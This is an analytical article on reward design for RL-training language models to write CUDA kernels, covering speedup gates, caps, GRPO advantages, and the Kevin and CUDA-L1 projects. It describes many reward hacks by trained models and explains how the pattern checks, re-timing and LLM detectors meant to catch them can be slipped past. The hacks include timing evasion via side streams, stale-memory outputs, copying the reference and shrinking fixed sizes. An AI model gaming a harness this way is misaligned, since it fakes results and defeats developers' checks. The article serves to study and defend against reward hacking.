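# Correctness gates, caps and logarithms in speedup rewards for training models to write GPU kernels

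## How a measured speedup becomes a training signal

A GPU kernel is a program that runs one computation on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in modern AI. The computation can be as small as adding two arrays or as large as a whole neural network layer. Most researchers never write kernels themselves and instead use PyTorch, a Python library that calls kernels specialists have tuned for each operation. A purpose-built kernel can still run faster, often by fusing several operations into one. A GPU has a little fast memory and a lot of slow memory. A fused kernel fetches the data from slow memory once and does all the work on it, while separate kernels would have to fetch it again for every operation.

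Good kernels are scarce because writing them takes experts a long time. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a fast kernel for the attention operation in Transformers. It appeared five years after the Transformer did, and moving it to NVIDIA's Hopper chips took two more years. Language models might do such work faster, but they have had few examples to learn from. CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programming, makes up only 0.073% of one popular code corpus. Reinforcement learning is a way around this shortage because nobody has to supply example solutions. The model writes kernels, software tests and times them, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of kernel that scored well. Much of what the model learns therefore depends on how the score is calculated.

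### What the harness measures

KernelBench is a set of 250 tasks with a procedure for scoring the answers. One hundred tasks contain a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication, another hundred contain a short sequence of operations that a kernel could fuse, and the last fifty are entire networks. Each task gives the model a reference implementation, a PyTorch class called Model, and functions that generate random inputs of a fixed size. The model has to return a class called ModelNew that produces the same outputs faster. In one example, the reference multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix, and the sample answer contains a CUDA kernel for the multiplication and the code that lets PyTorch call it. The model can choose which operations to replace and which to leave to PyTorch.

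The harness, meaning the software that compiles, tests and times the answer, then works through these steps:

1. It compiles the code and runs it. Code that fails to compile or crashes goes no further.
2. It runs the generated kernel and the reference on five sets of random inputs and compares the outputs.
3. It runs each of them three times to warm up the GPU and a hundred times for the measurement, and takes the mean time.

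The speedup is the reference's time divided by the generated kernel's time:

s = T_reference / T_kernel

If the reference takes 2 milliseconds and the generated kernel takes 1, the speedup is 2x. A speedup below 1 means the generated kernel is slower than the reference. Two projects that trained models on tasks of this kind, *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) and *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), measure speed only for kernels that have passed the correctness test.

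Step 2 tests correctness but does not prove it. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically on every input, so Ouyang and colleagues used random testing, with five inputs as a compromise between reliability and efficiency. They checked this choice on a hundred generated kernels. Fifty passed all five tests and also passed a hundred, the nineteen with wrong output values failed every test, and no kernel passed some tests and failed others. This is decent evidence that ordinary bugs tend to show up at once, but much weaker evidence about kernels that pass by some trick, because a trick that works on five random inputs may well work on a hundred. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) judged five inputs too few and used 1,000. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) lists several later works that found weaknesses in KernelBench's correctness testing.

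### From speedup to reward

Reinforcement learning needs one number per answer. The speedup alone would be a bad choice, since a kernel that does nothing is very fast. Hence the correctness gate: a kernel earns nothing for speed unless it passes the correctness test. Write c = 1 for a kernel that passes and c = 0 for one that fails. The gated reward is

R = c · s

so a wrong kernel at 50x earns 0 × 50 = 0, and a correct one at 2x earns 1 × 2 = 2.

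A cap puts an upper limit k on the speedup that counts:

R = c · min(s, k)

Liu and colleagues set the limit at 3. A correct kernel at 2x then still contributes 2, while 5x and 200x both contribute 3.

Log-scaling replaces the speedup by its logarithm, so that each doubling adds the same amount:

R = c · log₂(s)

With a base-2 logarithm, a 2x speedup earns a reward of 1, 4x earns 2 and 200x earns about 7.6. But a correct kernel that only matches the reference earns 0, the same as a failed one, and a correct kernel at half the reference's speed earns −1, which is worse than failing. A logarithmic reward therefore needs a separate bonus for correctness, or a floor.

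All three formulas rely on c being right, and sometimes it isn't. An exploit is a kernel that the harness scores as correct and fast although it does not do the intended work at that speed. Li and colleagues found one early in their own training. KernelBench timed only the main CUDA stream (a stream is a queue of work for the GPU), and their model learned to put work on other streams, where it wasn't timed. The outputs were correct, but 82 of 250 generated implementations used this exploit, producing an overall speedup of 18x that was entirely artificial. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a post from the group behind the benchmark, describes a kernel that does no work at all and can still pass, because the harness reads the output from memory it has used before, which can already contain the right answer. Liu and colleagues show a third kind of exploit, in which the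 model writes a genuine-looking kernel, never calls it, and skips the real computation in the mode that the harness uses.

A model can also exploit the reward without any measured gain in speed, by copying the PyTorch reference into its answer. The copy passes the test at a speedup of about 1.0x and receives whatever reward is given for correctness.

The gate offers no protection against any of these exploits, because it multiplies the reward by c, and c is already 1 for an exploit that has passed the checks. The exploit therefore gets the same reward as an honest kernel, one that does the intended work, with the same reported speedup. A better harness can catch more exploits, but the shape of the reward can only change how much the uncaught ones gain. For each design, we should therefore ask how much an exploit that passes the checks gains in reward, in advantage, and over an honest kernel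 written for the same task.

The gain in reward follows directly from the formulas. The other two gains also depend on what the training algorithm does with the reward.

### From reward to advantage

Kevin and CUDA-L1 both train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second model, typically about as large as the one in training, to estimate the score an answer should get. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same task and uses their average reward as the baseline. The difference between an answer's reward and this average is called its advantage. Training makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers per question, while Baronio and colleagues sampled 16 kernels per task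 in their single-turn training.

The advantage comes in two forms. For a group of G answers with rewards R₁ to R_G and mean reward R̄, the plain form is

A_i = R_i − R̄

and the standardised form, which is the one in ordinary GRPO, divides this by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

Â_i = (R_i − R̄) / σ, with σ = √[ (1/G) · Σ (R_j − R̄)² ]

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argued for dropping the division by σ. Because σ differs from question to question, dividing by it gives some questions more weight than others for no good reason, which the paper calls a question-level difficulty bias. The variant without the division is called Dr. GRPO. Liu and colleagues do not divide either, but they compare each answer with the average of the *other* answers in its group, a method called leave-one-out. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick,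 2026) shows that this equals the plain advantage multiplied by G/(G − 1), which is 16/15 for a group of 16, so it is hardly a third form.

The choice between the two forms matters a great deal for exploits. Suppose that G − 1 answers in a group earn the same reward r and one answer earns r + x. The mean is r + x/G. The high answer lies above the mean by x − x/G, which is x(G − 1)/G, and each of the others lies below it by x/G. The average of the squared distances is

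σ² = (1/G) · [ x²(G − 1)²/G² + (G − 1) · x²/G² ] = x²(G − 1)/G²

and so σ = x√(G − 1)/G. The standardised advantage of the high answer is then

Â = [ x(G − 1)/G ] / [ x√(G − 1)/G ] = √(G − 1)

The x cancels, so in a group of 16 the one high answer gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, whatever its reward, and the other fifteen get about −0.26 each.

If the fifteen other kernels fail the test and get reward 0, and the high-scoring answer is an exploit, the exploit's advantage is 3.87 whether it reports a speedup of 2x or 200x. A cap or a logarithm doesn't change this, so long as the exploit still earns more than the rest. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the advantage is 15x/16, where x is the reported speedup. That comes to 1.9 at 2x and 187.5 at 200x, and a cap at 3 would reduce the 187.5 to 2.8.

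Groups in which only one kernel earns a reward do occur, at least early in training or on hard tasks, when most kernels fail. Baronio and colleagues found that their smaller models often copied or wrapped the PyTorch reference. They suggest that these kernels were probably the only ones in their groups to earn any reward, and were "disproportionately reinforced due to advantage normalization". A copied reference runs at about the reference's own speed, so its reward was modest, but that didn't prevent the reinforcement. When all sixteen kernels in a group fail, their rewards are equal and the group contributes nothing to training, but if one of them earns a reward through an exploit, the group's whole training signal comes from that exploit.

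Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) get the same 3.87 in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*. They are concerned about models that guess the right option in a multiple-choice question. With right-or-wrong rewards and a group of 16, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of 3.87, while a correct answer in an evenly split group gets 1. Within the same group, a lucky guess gets the same advantage as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning. Wang, Basu and colleagues also point out that GRPO's clipping step doesn't limit the advantage. It limits how far the probability of an answer can move from its old value before the update stops counting.

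√(G − 1) is also the highest standardised advantage that any answer in a group can have, which is 3.87 for a group of 16. If one answer lies a distance d above the mean, the others together must lie d below it, and the sum of their squared distances is smallest when they share that shortfall equally. σ is therefore at least d/√(G − 1), which limits d/σ to √(G − 1). Code that computes the sample standard deviation, dividing by G − 1 instead of G, lowers the limit to (G − 1)/√G, or 3.75 for a group of 16. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a setting in its widely used training library that subtracts the group's mean but takes the standard deviation over the whole batch of tasks. Under that setting the limit no longer holds, and a lone exploit in a batch with little other variation can have an advantage well above it.

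*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes dividing by the group's standard deviation as putting the most weight on groups that are nearly unanimous. Bay and Yearick prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the update from a whole group is largest when the answers split evenly. Both are correct, because the first concerns the push on a single answer and the second concerns the sum over the group. In a group of sixteen, a lone success gets a push of 3.87, which is less than the combined push on the eight successes in an even split, which get 1 each. By Bay and Yearick's formula, the update from a group of G answers with k successes scales with √(k(G − k))/G, which is 0.24 for a lone success and 0.5 for an even split. Without the division, the two figures are 0.06 and 0.25. The division therefore raises a lone-success group's weight from a little under a quarter of an evenly split group's weight to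 a little under half, a real but not overwhelming boost for an exploit on its first appearance.

Dropping the division by the group's standard deviation can either shrink or enlarge an exploit's advantage. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, it shrinks a lone winner's advantage by nearly a factor of three in a group of 8. With speedups as rewards, the effect depends on how far the exploit's reward exceeds the others. If it exceeds them all by x in a group of 16, the two forms give the same advantage at x = 16/√15, or about 4.1. Below that, the exploit's advantage is smaller without the division, and above it, larger. Comparisons between training runs need some care because the learning rate and gradient clipping rescale the updates. Baronio and colleagues clip the gradient's overall size at 0.05, but this shrinks the contribution of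 every answer in the batch by the same factor, so an exploit with an advantage of 187.5 keeps its outsized share.

The other answers no longer tie once the group contains an honest kernel that works. Suppose the reward is the raw speedup and a group has fourteen failures at 0, one honest kernel at 2x and one exploit. If the exploit's reported speedup is 4x, the standardised advantages are 3.44 for the exploit and 1.54 for the honest kernel, and training reinforces both. If it is 200x, the exploit's advantage rises only to 3.87, but the honest kernel's falls to −0.22. Training then makes a correct kernel that doubles the speed less likely, because the exploit raises the group's average reward above 2. In such a group, the honest kernel's advantage turns negative when the exploit's reported speedup is more than 15 times the honest one, whether or not advantages are divided by the standard deviation.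 Li and colleagues report a median speedup of 1.42x for their finished model over the 250 KernelBench tasks. For an honest kernel at that speed, the advantage would turn negative once the exploit's reported speedup passed about 21x.

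## Kevin: a correctness gate with an uncapped speedup

Kevin is a 32-billion-parameter model that writes CUDA kernels. Baronio and colleagues trained it from QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, on 180 KernelBench tasks. Half of the tasks contain a single operation, and the other half contain a short sequence of operations. Cognition AI has released the weights as *Kevin-32B*.

Every kernel gets the score

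S = 0.3 · c + s · c

with c and s as before, so a wrong kernel still scores 0. A correct kernel scores 0.8 at half of PyTorch's speed, 1.3 at the same speed and 2.3 at twice the speed. There is no cap, so an exploit with a reported speedup of 18x scores 18.3.

Baronio and colleagues chose the bonus of 0.3 after small training runs on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When they set the bonus to 1, the reward levelled off and later fell, because the model concentrated on correct kernels and explored speed too little. The reward also levelled off with no bonus. The failure with a bonus of 1 is plausible because a larger bonus makes the same speedup a smaller relative gain. Going from half of PyTorch's speed to its full speed raises the score by a third with a bonus of 1, from 1.5 to 2, and by more than 60% with a bonus of 0.3, from 0.8 to 1.3. The evidence for 0.3 consists of training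 curves from single-turn runs that all rewarded the raw speedup, so it doesn't show whether a cap or a logarithm would have done better.

Baronio and colleagues also tried giving credit for intermediate steps, such as producing code that compiles, and subtracting a penalty for long answers. They dropped both because they led to reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the intended work) or made the model worse. With the length penalty, a 14-billion-parameter model stopped writing out its reasoning within ten training steps. Credit for compiling could reward a program that does nothing, which is easy to write. If every kernel in a group failed the test and such a program was the only one to compile, then with standardised advantages a credit of 0.1 would reinforce it as strongly as a score of 1.3 would reinforce the only correct kernel in a group.

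### Credit for earlier turns

First attempts at a kernel are rarely good, so Kevin's training gives the model four turns per trajectory. After each turn, the harness returns an error message or, if the kernel is correct, the measured speedup. The next prompt contains the earlier kernels, the model's summaries of its reasoning and the harness's feedback.

Scoring each turn on its own would give nothing to a failed attempt that put the model on the right track. Giving every turn the best score in the trajectory would hide which turns had helped. Baronio and colleagues took a middle course and added the later scores at a discount, so that the return for turn t is

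R_t = S_t + 0.4 · S_{t+1} + 0.4² · S_{t+2} + …

up to the last turn. One of their test runs shows what this is for. The task was a 3D convolution followed by three cheap operations. The model's first kernel ran at 1.06x, the second did not compile, the third ran at 0.61x because of a change to the loop order, and the fourth made a better change of the same kind and ran at 1.19x. (The run went on, and turn 7 reached 1.93x.) The table gives the returns that these four turns would earn in training, next to two hypothetical trajectories with an exploit at 18x, the artificial speedup that Li and colleagues found in their own training.

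| Turn | Convolution: score | Convolution: return | One exploit: score | One exploit: return | Repeated exploit: score | Repeated exploit: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.60 | 0 | 7.32 | 0 | 11.42 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 28.55 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 1.51 | 0 | 0 | 18.3 | 25.62 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 0 | 0 | 18.3 | 18.3 |

In the convolution example, the slow third kernel earns slightly more than the fourth, which is reasonable because it led to the fourth. But the same rule also passes credit back from an exploit. An exploit that scores 18.3 in turn 2 adds 0.4 × 18.3, or 7.3, to the return for turn 1, even if the kernel in turn 1 was broken. In a trajectory with a legitimate 2x kernel in all four turns, the first turn's return is only 3.7. With the raw speedup as the reward, a broken kernel followed by an exploit can thus earn about twice as much as a good kernel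 followed by other good ones.

Repeating an exploit makes this worse, and the set-up makes that likely, because once an exploit has passed, the next prompt contains its code, its measured speedup and a request for something faster still. *KernelBench-Verified* points to a related risk of feedback over several turns. A model that learns which hidden tests it has failed can adjust its output to pass them without fixing the bug.

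Baronio and colleagues also tried using the largest discounted score instead of the sum. The return for turn 2 would then stay at 18.3 however often the exploit recurred, but turn 1 would still get 7.3. They kept the sum, with a discount factor of 0.4, because it gave the best results over eight turns.

GRPO then standardises the returns for each task in one group of 64, from 16 trajectories of four turns each. Suppose one trajectory contains the exploit in turn 2, another has an honest 2x kernel in every turn, and the other fourteen fail throughout. The exploit's advantage is 7.01, the broken kernel before it gets 2.66, and the first honest kernel gets 1.24. If the exploit had failed the test, that honest kernel's advantage would have been 4.48. If the exploit had passed but speedups were capped at 3, it would have been 3.90. Liu and colleagues later added this cap to a similar formula.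 Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* combines the same cap with up to three retries after a failure, for kernels written in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA.

If the honest trajectory also fails, the size of the exploit's speedup no longer affects the advantages. The exploit then has an advantage of 7.36, and the broken kernel before it has 2.85. Replacing the exploit with a copy of the PyTorch reference, which scores 1.3, leaves both advantages unchanged because the two returns and the standard deviation shrink in proportion. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) uses a similar discounted sum, with a factor of 0.6 over three turns, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation because in many early groups every attempt fails or the rewards are nearly equal.

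### Results on new tasks

Baronio and colleagues tested Kevin on 100 tasks unseen in training. Twenty came from KernelBench, and the team built the other eighty in the same style by combining one compute-heavy operation, such as a convolution, with two to five others and having a language model write the PyTorch program. Each model generated 128 kernels per task, in 16 trajectories of eight turns. In the table, "best" uses each task's best result across the 16 trajectories, and "average" uses the mean.

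| Model | Correct, best | Correct, average | Mean speedup, best | Mean speedup, average | Tasks beating PyTorch, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | 82% | 46% | 1.10x | 0.40x | 43% |
| Same base model, single-turn training | 82% | 45% | 0.85x | 0.35x | 43% |
| QwQ-32B, before training | 56% | 11% | 0.53x | 0.08x | 23% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 38% | 22% | 0.78x | 0.27x | 21% |

Training raised correctness from 56% to 82% and the mean speedup from 0.53x to 1.10x. Single-turn training alone achieved the whole gain in correctness, so the discounted return added only speed. These results show that a model can learn from an uncapped speedup when the harness blocks the exploits the model finds. Baronio and colleagues didn't train a capped version for comparison, so we can't tell from these results whether leaving out the cap helped.

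Kevin's mean speedup of 0.40x appears to count failures as zero. If so, the 46% of results that were correct averaged about 0.87x, which is slower than PyTorch. A kernel at that speed scores 1.17, less than the 1.3 that a copy of the reference scores.

### Copies of the reference

In early experiments by Baronio and colleagues, the smaller models, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, did copy the reference. Some answers called the PyTorch operation directly, for example torch.nn.ReLU where the task asked for a ReLU kernel. Others put a faulty CUDA kernel in a try block and called PyTorch in the except branch, so PyTorch ran when the kernel failed. Still others defined the new class as an empty subclass of the reference, so the harness compared the reference with itself.

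All of these answers run PyTorch's own code, with a speedup of about 1.0x. A cap at 3x, or any level above 1x, would not have changed their score.

Baronio and colleagues think hacking typically appears when tasks are too hard for the model. This fits their view that normalisation magnifies a copy's reward when nothing else in its group earns one. The square-root result shows that the copy's modest score doesn't weaken this effect. It is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that most copies in those early runs were alone in their groups.

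The score favours copies even when an honest kernel succeeds, so normalisation is probably not the whole explanation. Suppose a single-turn group of 16 has one honest kernel that runs at half of PyTorch's speed and scores 0.8, three copies, and twelve failures. The honest kernel has an advantage of 0.97 and each copy has 1.93, so training reinforces both, but the copies twice as strongly. As copies spread, the group's average rises. With ten copies it passes 0.8, the honest kernel's advantage turns negative, and training discourages the only honest kernel in the group. Dropping the division by the standard deviation would not prevent this, since the division never changes the sign of an advantage.

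### Forbidden patterns and a stronger base model

To stop the copying, Baronio and colleagues changed the evaluation to give a reward of 0 to any answer that uses PyTorch's ready-made operations from torch.nn or torch.nn.functional, or that contains try, except or pass, the Python keyword that fills an empty class body. The prompt still allows torch.nn for parameters, containers and initialisation, which a legitimate answer needs.

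Setting a copy's reward to zero works where a cap can't, because the copy then scores no higher than a failed kernel. If the only "success" in a group is a copy, all the rewards become zero and the group contributes nothing to training. In the group with ten copies and one genuine kernel, only the genuine kernel still gets a reward, and its advantage rises from slightly negative to 3.87.

The other remedy was to switch to QwQ-32B, because a more capable model should more often produce a legitimate solution to learn from. This can only have solved part of the problem, since QwQ-32B before training found no correct kernel for 44 of the 100 test tasks in 128 attempts each. If the training tasks were about as hard, a copy that slipped past the checks would still often have been the only attempt rewarded. Baronio and colleagues report no run that separates the effect of the new model from that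 of the checks.

The stronger model also avoided the work in a subtler way. On tasks with several operations, it fused the simple ones, such as ReLU or a maximum, and left the convolution, which was the part worth optimising, to PyTorch. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimisation. Such a kernel is correct and contains some custom code, but it brings almost no speedup, so a cap would again make no difference. Baronio and colleagues responded with the strict version of their rule, which gives a reward of 0 to any answer containing a PyTorch functional operator. The cruder hack does not disappear with scale either. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists direct calls to the reference's own operator among the hacks of a far more capable model.

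Kevin's training relied heavily on these checks because it did little to keep the model near its starting point. Many projects add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from the base model's behaviour. Baronio and colleagues tried one, found that it slowed learning, and set it to zero. They also used a variant of GRPO called Clip-Higher, which lets the probability of a well-rewarded answer grow further before clipping stops the update. Both choices make sense for a model that has to discover new kernels, but they also let it move faster towards any exploit that passes the checks.

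Pattern checks catch only the patterns on their list. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab counts calls to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of tuned matrix routines, among the common hacks, but a search for torch.nn would not find one. The checks also give a score of 0 to a correct kernel that contains a harmless try block.

Kevin's defence against exploits that report large speedups was in the harness. KernelBench reused output memory that could still hold the reference's answer, so kernels that computed only part of the output, or none of it, could pass. If such a kernel did a tenth of the work in a tenth of the time, Kevin's formula would give it 10.3, about eight times the reward for a copy of the reference. Baronio and colleagues closed this gap by running the generated kernel before the reference. They also enlarged the inputs of many tasks, because with small inputs the fixed overhead of launching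 a kernel made up much of the measured time. KernelBench's ReLU task, for instance, took 0.013 milliseconds on an H100 GPU before Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged it, and 6.97 milliseconds afterwards.

Baronio and colleagues first released the paper in July 2025. The ICLR 2026 version has the same score, discount factor and main results. It still relies on rule-based checks against hacking and does not cap the speedup.

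## CUDA-L1: clipped rewards and a second measurement for large speedups

Kevin's reward used whatever speedup the harness reported for a kernel that passed. In CUDA-L1, Li and colleagues required a large speedup to pass further checks before it counted, and then clipped unusually high rewards. They trained the model from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.

CUDA-L1 rewards speed only in its third stage of training. In the first stage, Li and colleagues had six language models, including DeepSeek-V3, write kernels for the 250 KernelBench tasks, then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on the 2,105 that ran and gave correct outputs. In the second, the model trained on its own correct kernels, regardless of their speed. The third stage uses GRPO. Because the model can already write correct kernels by then, groups with a single success among failures should be rarer than they were early in Kevin's training,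 and a typical group should contain several correct kernels at modest speedups.

### Half an hour of timing

Li and colleagues found that the same code gave noticeably different times from one run to the next, and that this noise made training unstable. Their measurement goes far beyond KernelBench's hundred runs:

1. Each kernel gets an A100 GPU to itself. Sharing a GPU made the times vary more, even when the other work on it looked light.
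2. The harness runs the reference and the generated kernel in pairs and picks the order at random each time, because the second to run benefits from a warm cache. It keeps going for 30 minutes, enough for tens of thousands of pairs and sometimes a million.
3. It divides the measured speedups into seven buckets and averages each bucket. If the variance between the seven averages exceeds 0.005, it discards the evaluation.
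4. It takes the median of the seven averages.
5. It cuts the result to two decimal places, rounding towards 1, so 1.118 becomes 1.11 and 0.992 becomes 1.00.

In symbols, with b₁ to b₇ for the bucket averages, the reward before rounding is

r = median(b₁, …, b₇)

This deals well with random error. If the speedups from single pairs scatter by 10% and a bucket holds 10,000 of them, the bucket's average is off by about 0.1%, provided the errors are independent. Using the median rather than the mean makes little difference, because the variance test has already removed the high-variance cases. A variance of 0.005 is a standard deviation of about 0.07, and a median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean, so using the mean would change a surviving score by at most about 0.07.

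The variance limit is also much stricter for fast kernels, since it doesn't grow with the speedup. A standard deviation of 0.07 is 5% of a 1.42x speedup but only 0.4% of an 18x speedup. A legitimate kernel with a very large speedup must therefore give very steady timings. An exploit that does its work outside the timed interval may meet the same requirement easily.

More timing cannot remove an error that recurs in every round, and it may make one exploit more effective. Some of CUDA-L1's kernels stored their outputs under the memory address of the input and returned the stored output when the same address came up again. If the harness reuses an address for longer, it spreads the time for the one real computation over more rounds. In a few cases the stored output passed the correctness test even though it belonged to a different input, because the test tolerates small differences.

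### The second GPU

Even after half an hour of timing, Li and colleagues still saw occasional large speedups that weren't real, which they attributed to "GPU turbulence". If a speedup is above 3x, or more than twice the previous best, their harness therefore measures the kernel again on another GPU of the same type. It accepts the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%, so a kernel that first scores 18x must score between 16.2x and 19.8x on the second GPU. MusaCoder, another kernel-writing project, counts implausible speedups as failures, whereas CUDA-L1 gives them full credit at this stage if the second measurement confirms them.

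The rule is a good test for noise, because a glitch on one GPU is unlikely to recur at the same size on another. But it detects exploits poorly, because both GPUs run the same harness, and an exploit that depends on a flaw in it will produce much the same speedup on each.

The stream exploit depends on this kind of flaw. KernelBench placed one time marker on the GPU's main stream before the generated code ran and another after it. When the generated code moved its work to other streams, the GPU reached the second marker while the computation was still running. The exploit is not specific to one GPU. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists computing on one stream while timing another among the common hacks on KernelBench, so CUDA-L1 was not an isolated case.

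Li and colleagues fixed the timing code by making the main stream wait for all the extra streams before the harness records the end time. They add that changing the prompt alone would not have been enough. Their published code loops over a list of the generated program's streams, so it presumably depends on that list being complete. Waiting for the whole GPU to finish instead would make the list unnecessary.

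Some exploits produce speedups too small to trigger the second measurement. CUDA-L1 also learned to reduce computation by shrinking quantities that the task fixes, such as the batch size or the number of features. Suppose the best kernel so far runs at 1.2x, and a new one halves the batch and is measured at 2x. That is below both 3x and twice the previous best (2.4x), so if the kernel passes the correctness test, it keeps its score without a second measurement.

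### A model that checks for cheating

Li and colleagues also used a second language model, DeepSeek-R1, to look for exploits in the code. When the reward makes a "significant leap", DeepSeek-R1 reads the new kernel and judges whether it exploits the reward. Its prompt includes the three most similar cases from a database of known hacks, which grows whenever a new kind of hack turns up. In a blog post, Li and colleagues say the database has more than 500 patterns and improved detection by 25%. They also say that suspicious speedups, such as more than 10x on a simple operation, trigger further checks of the outputs, memory use and GPU utilisation.

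DeepSeek-R1 identified the hacks over 60% of the time. If the reward is the raw speedup, cheating can still get a higher average reward than legitimate optimization at that detection rate. Suppose an exploit has a measured speedup of 18x, the checker catches it 60% of the time, and a caught kernel gets no reward. The exploit's average reward is 0.4 × 18 = 7.2, about five times the reward for a legitimate kernel at CUDA-L1's median speedup of 1.42x. At the same detection rate, an exploit measured at 3x averages 1.2, less than the legitimate kernel. A checker this accurate can therefore discourage small exploits, but the reward function also has to limit the reward for large ones.

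The real detection rate may also be lower, because the 60% leaves out any hacks that Li and colleagues didn't recognise. The checker also doesn't look at every kernel. The first stream exploit for a task would probably cause a leap in reward, but later ones might not if the leap is measured against the model's recent rewards.

False alarms matter too, because some large speedups are real. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. The reference builds the full 4,096 by 4,096 diagonal matrix, which is almost entirely zeros, and does a full matrix multiplication. CUDA-L1's version skips building that matrix and multiplies each row of the second matrix by the matching diagonal entry. It gives the same answer 64 times faster, in one line of PyTorch. A checker that flagged every large speedup as cheating would suppress some of the best solutions the model found, and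 a 60% detection rate doesn't measure how often real speedups are flagged.

### What the clip does to an exploit

The last defence, which Li and colleagues call reward smoothing, changes the reward after the measurement. It subtracts a mean μ from the reward, divides by a standard deviation σ, and clips the result to a fixed range:

r_smooth = clip((r − μ)/σ, −k, k), with k = 1.5

CUDA-L1 clips rewards to between −1.5 and 1.5 to keep training from putting too much weight on any one high-scoring kernel, "whether legitimate or not".

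Li and colleagues justify the value of 1.5 on the grounds that a 1.5x speedup over PyTorch is already a significant achievement. In the blog post they call it "the maximum reasonable speedup". This is a mistake about units. The clipped quantity is a number of standard deviations, so the speedup at which the clip takes effect is

μ + 1.5σ

A limit of 1.5 standard deviations above the mean is 1.8x if rewards have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and 18x if they have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 10. A fixed limit of 1.5x would have suited CUDA-L1 badly, because a quarter of its final kernels run at 2.25x or faster and would all have earned the same reward as a kernel at 1.5x.

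The clip's effect on an exploit also depends on where μ and σ come from and what happens after the clip. In the paper they are the mean and standard deviation of "the reward distribution", which could mean the group, while in the blog post they are rolling statistics updated every 100 iterations. The paper introduces smoothing as a departure from standard GRPO and then adds that rewards are "further" normalised within each group, which suggests that smoothing comes before the usual standardisation.

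That order would undo much of the clip's effect. Suppose one kernel in a group of 16 beats fifteen equal ones. If μ and σ come from the group, the first standardisation gives the winner 3.87, the clip cuts this to 1.5, and the second standardisation raises it back to 3.87. This follows from the square-root result, because the winner is still the only answer above the rest. If μ and σ are rolling statistics, the winner also ends at 3.87, as long as it remains ahead after clipping.

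Honest kernels with varied speedups are more realistic at this stage of training. Suppose fifteen honest kernels have speedups spread evenly from 0.8x to 1.5x, and the sixteenth is an exploit at 18x. The table gives the advantages under several interpretations of the procedure.

| Treatment of the rewards | Exploit, 18x | Fastest honest kernel, 1.5x | Slowest honest kernel, 0.8x |
|---|---|---|---|
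| Standardised in the group, no clip | 3.87 | −0.17 | −0.34 |
| Clipped using the group's μ and σ, then standardised again | 3.85 | −0.06 | −0.46 |
| Standardised in the group, then clipped, with no further step | 1.50 | −0.17 | −0.34 |
| Clipped using rolling μ = 1.2 and σ = 0.4, then standardised in the group | 2.33 | 1.18 | −1.49 |
| The same, after exploits at 18x have become a tenth of recent rewards | 3.86 | −0.10 | −0.41 |

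Without a clip, the exploit raises the group's average to 2.2, and training discourages all fifteen honest kernels, including the fastest. Clipping with the group's own statistics and standardising again changes almost nothing. If the clip is the final step, it more than halves the push towards the exploit, but the fastest honest kernel still has a negative advantage because the group's average was calculated with the exploit's full 18x score before the clip.

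Rolling statistics work much better. The clip then acts as a cap on the speedup itself, at 1.8x in this example, and it applies before the exploit can distort the group's average. The fastest legitimate kernel gets an advantage of 1.18, so training reinforces it, although the exploit's advantage is still about twice as large.

This cap moves with the mean and standard deviation of recent rewards. Once a tenth of those rewards come from exploits that score 18x, the mean is 2.88 and the standard deviation about 5.05, so rewards are clipped only above 10.5x. The advantages of legitimate kernels then turn negative again. Protection is most important when exploits are spreading, but the cap weakens as they spread and works best against the first few.

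The clip can fail altogether if exploits are common enough. Suppose a share p of recent rewards comes from exploits that all report the same speedup, and all the other rewards are equal. The exploits then lie √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean, whatever speedup they report. This falls below 1.5 when p is greater than 1/3.25, or about 31%, and the clip then leaves their rewards unchanged. In Li and colleagues' early training, the stream exploit appeared in 82 of 250 implementations, or 32.8%, which would put the exploits 1.43 standard deviations above the mean. That count covers only the implementations they examined, not every answer sampled in training, and real exploits differ in speed, so the largest rewards would still have been clipped. Even so, a clip at 1.5 standard deviations is a weak defence when cheating is that common.

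Together, the paper and the blog post favour the last two rows of the table, with rolling statistics first and group standardisation second, but neither explicitly states the full procedure. The changes the team has described to the public repository concern benchmarks and timing, so they don't settle the order either. Li and colleagues also mention "additional dampening" for suspicious high rewards but give no formula. They publish detection figures for the checker and its database, but the blog post has no comparable figure for smoothing.

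A fixed cap on the speedup would avoid both problems, because it wouldn't rise as exploits spread and would apply to the rewards before they are averaged across the group. It would still leave a lone exploit among equal failures at 3.87.

### Exploits as examples in later prompts

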